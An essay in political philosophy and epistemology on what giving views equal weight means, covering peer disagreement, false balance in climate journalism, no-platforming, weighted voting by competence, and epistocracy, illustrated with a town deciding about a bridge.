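### Four claims about equal weight

Someone who wants a town to give every view about its bridge equal weight may be asking for a right to speak, fair consideration, equal credence (the same confidence in each view), or equal power over the decision. The council could grant any one of these without the others.

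| Claim | A case in which only this claim holds |
|---|---|
| Everyone may speak | The council gives every resident three minutes at the microphone, ignores them all and closes the bridge. |
| The council considers every view on its merits | The council lets nobody speak. A clerk writes down every argument for and against closure, and the councillors weigh them carefully, find some much better than others, and decide by themselves. |
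| Every view gets equal credence | An official finds three estimates of the repair cost, averages them without reading the reasons, takes no comments and decides alone. |
| Everyone has equal power | The town holds a referendum without any discussion. Each resident has one vote and pays no attention to what the neighbours think. |

The farmer has a claim to speak because the closure would affect her, even if she knows nothing about bridges. But being affected gives nobody a reason to believe her about the strength of the steel.

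Fair consideration can even rule out equal credence. If the councillors examine two arguments and find one much better, they should not be equally confident in both conclusions. Tom Robinson's jurors wronged him by letting prejudice determine how much they believed him. Giving every witness equal credence would not have corrected this, because they would have half believed his false accusers.

### Dahl's postulate

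The American political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that a government should give equal value to the goals of every adult citizen when deciding policy. Estlund quotes this postulate as an apparent example of pure fairness, so he thinks it leaves no room for better reasons to count for more.

Dahl can reasonably answer that his postulate applies when people decide and does not restrict how they argue beforehand. Suppose a retired engineer persuades two hundred neighbours that the bridge needs a weight limit. The government can give equal value to the neighbours' new goals, and the engineer still has one vote. Dahl's later account of democracy also suggests this reading, since it requires both equal votes at the decisive stage and a chance for citizens to understand what is at stake.

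Estlund's objection still has force if the postulate is meant to explain what makes a policy good. Suppose one resident wants the bridge closed to ruin a rival, and a farmer wants it open so she can reach her land. It may be right to count their votes equally, but their goals are not equally good reasons for a policy.

Deliberative democrats usually want more than equal votes. Cohen asks for both a strong presumption in favour of equally weighted votes and equal opportunities for effective influence. Requiring equal opportunities avoids Estlund's objection, because people who have them can still end up with unequal influence if some argue better. But Peter argues in *The Political Egalitarian’s Dilemma* that it is difficult to decide what has to be equal.

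A society could give everyone the same general resources, such as rights, income and access to public institutions. But a resident who cannot follow the engineer's report would still have much less influence. Alternatively, the society could try to equalise people's actual ability to take part. It would then have to settle which abilities matter and how much to spend on them, which are questions citizens ought to debate. Peter concludes that legitimacy suffers either way, and leans towards equal resources because this leaves more questions for citizens to decide.

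### Disagreement between equals

Votes settle what a group does, but each member still has to decide what to believe. The equal weight view holds that someone who disagrees with an epistemic peer, a person equally likely to be right about the question, should give the peer's opinion as much weight as their own.

The best-known example is a restaurant bill, which Peter adapted from David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). In Christensen's version, five friends agree to add a 20% tip to the bill and split the total evenly. One works out in her head that they owe $43 each, and another gets $45. The two have often done this before, and when they disagreed, each was right about half the time. Neither is tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks each should now regard the two answers as about equally likely. He compares them to two watches of the same make, one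 showing 4:10 and the other 4:20. Wearing one of the watches is no reason to trust it more.

Christensen argues that people should judge who is more likely to have made a mistake on grounds that do not depend on their own reasoning about the disputed question. He thinks the first friend would beg the question if she said that her friend must be wrong because she has done the sum and the answer is $43. Before either did the sum, both would have agreed that if they got different answers, each was equally likely to be wrong. They also knew that each would then have working that seemed convincing, so nothing has happened since to favour either of them.

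Christensen also rejects the tolerant-sounding response that both sides are reasonable and each may keep its opinion, because it amounts to ignoring the other side. Suppose two doctors have studied the same patient and the same research. One is 65% confident in a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other is only 35% confident in it. If the first doctor admits that the evidence supports the colleague's opinion just as well, it is hard to see how that doctor can justify prescribing the treatment.

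The philosopher Adam Elga, who also defends the equal weight view, argues that giving your own judgment more weight than an equal's has absurd results. Suppose you and an equally good judge watch a long series of close horse races, and nobody tells you who won. If it were reasonable to be 70% confident that you are right each time you disagree, then after a hundred disagreements you should think you got about seventy right and the other judge about thirty. You would have good reason to think you were the better judge, even though you had learned only that the two of you disagreed.

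#### Kelly's objection

Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, argues that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence the peers started with. Suppose two people study the same evidence, and one gives a hypothesis a probability of 80% while the other gives it 20%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. But if the evidence supports 20%, and the second person said 20% because they saw this, Kelly finds it implausible that the second person should move as far as the one who misread the evidence.

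The problem is worse when both are wrong. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but one peer says 70% and the other 90%. They meet, split the difference and settle on 80%. The equal weight view seems to make this a reasonable opinion, although neither had a good reason for it before they met. A defender could say that splitting the difference is necessary for a reasonable opinion but not sufficient. Kelly replies that in the first example, both people would then end up at 50% on the same evidence, yet only one of them would be reasonable.

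Kelly prefers the total evidence view, on which people should consider both the original evidence and their peers' opinions of it. He is right that two bad opinions do not add up to a good one. But his view is hard to act on, because misreading the evidence usually feels the same as reading it correctly. The equal weight view is better advice for people who know only that they disagree. People in a debate can also ask for each other's reasons, just as friends who disagree about a bill can check the sum together, and taking a peer's disagreement seriously gives them a motive to ask.

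The equal weight view also has trouble with disagreement about itself. If Elga regards Kelly as a peer on the subject, the view seems to require him to lose confidence in it. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) accepts that a view which always recommends giving ground can give incoherent advice, and he recommends giving ground on many matters but not on this one. That looks like special pleading, but he argues that any basic method of forming opinions must make an exception for itself to be consistent.

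### Why the equal weight view does not make all opinions equal

The equal weight view is that people should give equal weight to the opinions of their peers, not to everyone's. If a child who is just learning arithmetic says that each person owes $45, Christensen thinks an adult who got $43 need hardly worry, because of what the adult knows about children and arithmetic rather than because of the adult's own sum.

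He gives a similar reason for ignoring a friend whose answer is more than the whole bill. Checking an answer against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend evidently hasn't done it. People also know that parents overrate their own children, so they can discount a father's certainty that his son is the best violinist in the school even if they haven't heard every other pupil play.

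Reliability also depends on the subject. The council has good reason to believe the engineer rather than the farmer about the bridge's strength, and to believe the farmer about which of her fields flood in spring. Sometimes the right response to a disagreement is to adopt the other person's opinion entirely.

Moral and political disagreements are more difficult. Elga describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are. Since Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, she does not expect Beth to be right about abortion. She therefore does not regard Beth as a peer on that question, and the equal weight view does not require her to suspend judgement.

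A critic can object that Ann is marking Beth down because Beth rejects opinions that are themselves in dispute between them. Elga answers that if Ann set aside her opinions on the whole cluster of issues, she would have too little left to judge Beth by. That may be true, but it lets Ann and Beth each keep their convictions by thinking badly of the other's judgement. They would do better to look for evidence that both would accept, such as how often each has been right about predictions they could check, or how readily each admits a mistake. If this evidence favours neither, it would be sensible for both to be less sure of themselves. Even if it favours Ann, Beth's claim to speak and vote does not depend on her being Ann's peer.

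### Equal time and false balance

Newspapers and broadcasters cannot cover every view, so they must choose which to report and how prominently. Reporters often give each side of a dispute roughly equal attention. Critics call this false balance when nearly all the evidence supports one side.

In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) looked for bias created by balanced reporting in news articles about global warming. The articles appeared from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They sampled 636 of the 3,543 articles they found, and 340 of the sample dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming.

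| How the article treated the human contribution | Share of the 340 articles |
|---|---|
| Gave roughly equal attention to human causes and to natural causes alone | 52.65% |
| Gave both sides but emphasised the human contribution | 35.29% |
| Gave both sides but emphasised doubts about it | 6.18% |
| Presented only the case for it | 5.88% |

They compared this with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and found a significant difference in every year from 1990. The comparison is fairer for the later years. In 1990, the IPCC said natural variability could largely account for the warming up to then, so a balanced article that year was not obviously misleading. By 2001, it thought most of the recent warming was probably due to greenhouse gases.

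People still cite this count as if it described newspapers today. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, repeated the count for 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of the 2,662 articles that dealt with the causes of climate change, 90% represented the science accurately, 150 (about 6%) gave false balance, and 113 denied or minimised the human contribution. The two studies are not quite comparable, because the later one included letters and editorials, but the difference in method is unlikely to explain all of such a large change.

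Neither count measures how balanced articles affect readers. In theory, a newspaper could print both sides and prevent any misunderstanding by saying how many experts are on each. Koehler (2016) tested this remedy in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* by showing people what a panel of economists thought of one of four statements. Nearly all the economists agreed on two of the statements. For example, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars. The panel was split on the other two, such as whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs.

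Everyone saw the exact percentages, and some people also saw two short comments, one from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. Those who saw the comments thought there was less agreement on the two statements that nearly all the economists accepted, and they were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference to people's judgments of the statements on which the panel was split.

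Koehler found something similar with film reviews. People who saw how many good, mixed and bad reviews each film received were less able to tell widely praised films from mediocre ones if they also read the best and worst review of each. The difference was small. In one experiment, people who saw only the numbers gave the good films an average of 90 out of 100, and those who also read the two reviews gave them 88.

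In experiments, telling people how many experts were on each side did not entirely correct the effect of false balance. But the experiments did not test scientific disputes or subjects on which people already have strong opinions, and they mainly asked what people thought the experts believed. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) describes a study of climate coverage that found false balance can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus.

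Boykoff and Boykoff quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who thinks that equal weight is a good check on bias in reporting on political and social questions but not scientific ones. That rule is useful, though many disputes involve both kinds of question. A newspaper need not balance the engineer's measurements with the opinion of someone who has never examined the bridge. But when it reports on whether the town should pay for repairs, the farmer and the taxpayers who would rather spend the money elsewhere both deserve proper space, because measurements cannot settle that question.

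### Refusing a platform

Some people conclude that institutions should not invite certain speakers at all. The term "no-platforming" dates from the 1970s, when Britain's National Union of Students barred the fascist National Front from speaking at student unions. Campaigners have since tried to stop many other speakers, usually because they think the speakers' views are harmful, false or both.

Mill seems to oppose excluding views from debate, since he wanted people to hear even false opinions, and to hear them from someone who believed them. People who make his case today usually say that the best answer to a bad argument is a better one. In *Why no-platforming is sometimes a justifiable position*, Neil Levy (2019) replies that a better argument cannot undo all of the effect of an invitation. When a university invites someone to speak, it gives the audience a reason to think the speaker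 is worth hearing, whatever the speaker says. Levy calls this higher-order evidence, and a critic can refute every argument in the lecture without weakening it.

If a university asks someone who denies that vaccines work to debate an immunologist, the immunologist may win easily. But a listener who forgets the arguments may still remember that a university thought the question open enough to debate. Levy does not think this settles whether to refuse such speakers a platform, since he believes that free speech has value and that silencing people has drawbacks. He concludes only that when there is good reason to think a speaker is wrong, there is some reason to refuse them a platform, and that this reason is sometimes strong enough to justify doing so.

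Koehler's experiments indirectly support Levy, since people who read an expert's dissent overestimated how representative it was, even when shown the true figures. But the experiments did not test whether an invitation makes a speaker more credible. That probably depends on the forum. An invitation to give a university's annual lecture signals approval, but an invitation from a debating society that invites anyone controversial is little evidence of a speaker's merits.

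The philosophers Robert Simpson and Amia Srinivasan defend some refusals to invite speakers on different grounds. They argue that a university differs from a public square because academics constantly judge the content of what people say when they appoint colleagues, choose readings, mark essays and review papers, and academic freedom protects their right to do so. A geography department that declines to invite someone who thinks the earth is flat is applying the standards it applies to everything else. They concede that this argument gives little guidance when experts disagree about whether a view meets the standards of their subject.

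Mill's defence of free speech is a weak basis for claiming that every speaker has a right to an invitation. He objected mainly to governments and public opinion preventing people from speaking or hearing, and a speaker without an invitation can still write a book or hire a hall. His point about fallibility still applies, though. Experts have sometimes rejected views that turned out to be true, so a department has reason to invite a competent critic of its consensus from time to time. Stopping a lecture that other people have arranged and want to hear is different from not inviting the speaker, because it decides the question for those people as well, which is what Mill complained of.

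*Not up for debate*, an article from April 2026, argues that reasons from truth and knowledge can count for no-platforming at universities even when a question is open, and against it even when the question is settled. A speaker who invents data on an open question can leave an audience knowing less than before, while students who have never met a capable opponent of a settled view may not know why that view is right.

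None of this would justify a council refusing to let the farmer speak because she was wrong about the engineer's report. A visiting lecturer is there to offer the audience something, so it makes sense to ask whether the lecturer is worth hearing. But the farmer is there because the council is deciding what happens to her land.

### Equal votes and better decisions

A farmer's claim to speak does not mean her vote should count as much as an engineer's. If some people judge better than others, giving them more votes can produce better decisions.

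Take three people voting on whether the bridge is safe. An engineer is right 90% of the time, and two residents are each right 60% of the time. Each judges independently of the others. Under majority rule with equal votes, the group is right in any of these cases:

- All three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 32.4%.
- The engineer and exactly one resident are right: 0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 43.2%.
- Only the two residents are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6%.

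That makes 79.2%, so the group does worse than the engineer would alone, because equal votes let the two weaker judges overrule the best one.

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best way to weight such votes in 1982. If a voter is right with probability *p*, the vote should have a weight of

$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. The group adds up the weights on each side and chooses the heavier side. The engineer's weight is ln 9, or about 2.20, and each resident's is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The residents together have only 0.81, so the engineer always decides, and the group is right 90% of the time.

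The rule works because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds. Suppose the engineer says the bridge is safe and both residents say it is not. The engineer's opinion makes safety nine times as likely as danger. Each resident's opinion makes danger 1.5 times as likely as safety, and together they make it 2.25 times as likely. Nine divided by 2.25 is four, so the odds are still four to one that the bridge is safe. It would take six residents, all saying the bridge is unsafe, to outweigh the engineer. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because their opinion is evidence for the opposite view.

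Weighting votes helps less as the group grows. The table shows how often the group is right when one engineer votes with different numbers of residents.

| Group | Equal votes | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer and 2 residents | 79.2% | 90.0% |
| Engineer and 10 residents | 81.4% | 90.6% |
| Engineer and 100 residents | 98.2% | 98.8% |

In the largest group, the residents' mistakes mostly cancel out, and the engineer's opinion adds little. The formula assumes that voters are independent, that the two answers are equally likely beforehand and that mistakes in either direction are equally bad. If all the residents have read the same misleading newspaper, a hundred of them may judge no better than one, and the engineer's opinion deserves much more weight.

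The rule also needs an accurate estimate of each person's competence. Suppose the expert is really right only 55% of the time. A town that follows the expert alone will also be right 55% of the time, but it would be right 62.4% of the time if the expert and the two residents had equal votes. So weighted voting can be worse than equal voting if the town overestimates its experts.

### Plural voting and epistocracy

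Mill wanted everyone to have a vote but did not think everyone should have the same number. In an 1859 pamphlet, he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, perhaps three for a foreman and five or six for a lawyer, doctor or clergyman. He used occupation as a rough sign of an educated mind and objected to giving extra votes for property as such. In his later book on representative government, he added that poor people should be able to earn the extra votes by passing an examination, and that educated people should never have enough votes to outvote everyone else.

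His reasons were partly about results, but he also thought that a constitution teaches people something, and that it does harm if it declares that ignorance is entitled to as much power as knowledge. The idea was not unusual at the time. Until Parliament changed the law in 1948, many British graduates and business owners could vote twice in a general election.

Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, in which the law distributes political power partly according to knowledge. He compares voters to a jury. A defendant has a complaint if jurors convict without paying attention to the evidence, or because they dislike the defendant, even if the trial was otherwise fair. Voters also impose their decisions on people who cannot escape them, so Brennan thinks citizens have a right to competent decisions. He does not regard an equal vote as a sign of respect. A state that refuses someone a medical licence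 does not treat them as inferior, and he thinks people could see the vote in the same way.

Brennan considers several versions of epistocracy. A state could require voters to pass a test, give extra votes to people who pass, or let a council of knowledgeable citizens veto bad laws. In another version, everyone votes, answers some questions about basic political facts and gives details such as their income, race and sex. Statisticians then use this information to estimate what the same population would have wanted if everyone had been well informed, and the government adopts that result.

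This last proposal responds to the objection that people who pass the test would probably be richer and better educated than average. They might vote in their own interests or not know what life is like for everybody else. A statistical correction for income and race would deal with some of this, but it cannot correct for experiences nobody thought to ask about, and the statisticians would need to be competent and trustworthy. A citizen who lost an election can now count the ballots, but would find it much harder to check an estimate of what better-informed people would have wanted.

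#### Whether citizens could agree on a test

Estlund's reply to epistocracy does not require everyone to be equally competent. He thinks any ranking of citizens by political wisdom will be open to reasonable objections, which he calls the problem of invidious comparisons. If voters were tested on their knowledge before deciding about a bridge, an engineer writing the test would ask about loads and metal fatigue, while a farmer would ask about spring floods and the price of feed. Both subjects matter, and there is no neutral way to decide how many questions each should get. Knowing facts is also different from judging what is fair, so a voter with a perfect score might still be quite wrong about who should pay.

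Brennan answers that a test could stick to basic facts that nobody seriously disputes, such as which party controls the legislature. He also suggests that citizens could choose the test democratically, since people may be able to recognise competence even if they lack it. But the less disputed the questions are, the less the answers show about political judgement. And once the test is in force, people who fail it have less power to change it than people who pass.

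A defender of epistocracy can also turn Estlund's argument against democracy. Some reasonable people object to equal votes because they don't want ignorant voters to rule them. If a reasonable objection is enough to defeat a system, democracy seems to fail too. Estlund's best answer is that citizens have less to object to under equal votes, because epistocracy requires them to accept a neighbour as their political superior and democracy does not. This is a fair reason to start from equal votes and ask anyone who proposes something else to justify it. It does not prove that no departure from equal votes could be justified, and most people already accept one by not letting young children vote.

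### Who decides which views are reasonable

Estlund's reply works only if some objections, such as those of a man who insists on being king, do not count. Mouffe would ask who gave philosophers the authority to decide which objections count.

One answer is that a justification succeeds if all reasonable people accept it, including its rule about whose acceptance counts. Estlund points out in later work that this is not enough, because the members of a small sect might all agree that only they are reasonable. Their rule would pass its own test while excluding everyone else. He concludes that a theory of this kind needs a rule that is correct, and not merely accepted by the people it includes.

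Deciding that a view is reasonable does not make it so. Estlund has to defend his line between reasonable and unreasonable views by argument, and he can be mistaken about it. The argument against the would-be king is strong because it does not depend on any of his policies. He claims an authority over other people that he would not accept from them, and he can give them no reason for it that they could share. The argument for classing someone as unreasonable because they oppose a carbon tax would be much weaker, because it would assume an answer to the question under debate. As Christensen advises the friends in the restaurant, people should have grounds for discounting an opponent that do not simply repeat their own side of the dispute.

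In practice, somebody has to apply the line. Editors decide what to print, universities decide whom to invite, and courts decide whether a law violates basic rights. All of them make mistakes, but some mistakes are easier to correct than others. A speaker whom one university turns away can go to another, and an editor who ignores a good argument can print it next week. Citizens who lose their votes because others think their views unreasonable also lose much of their power to get the decision reversed. That is a good reason to be very cautious in drawing the line when it affects who may vote, and to allow more discretion over who gives a lecture.
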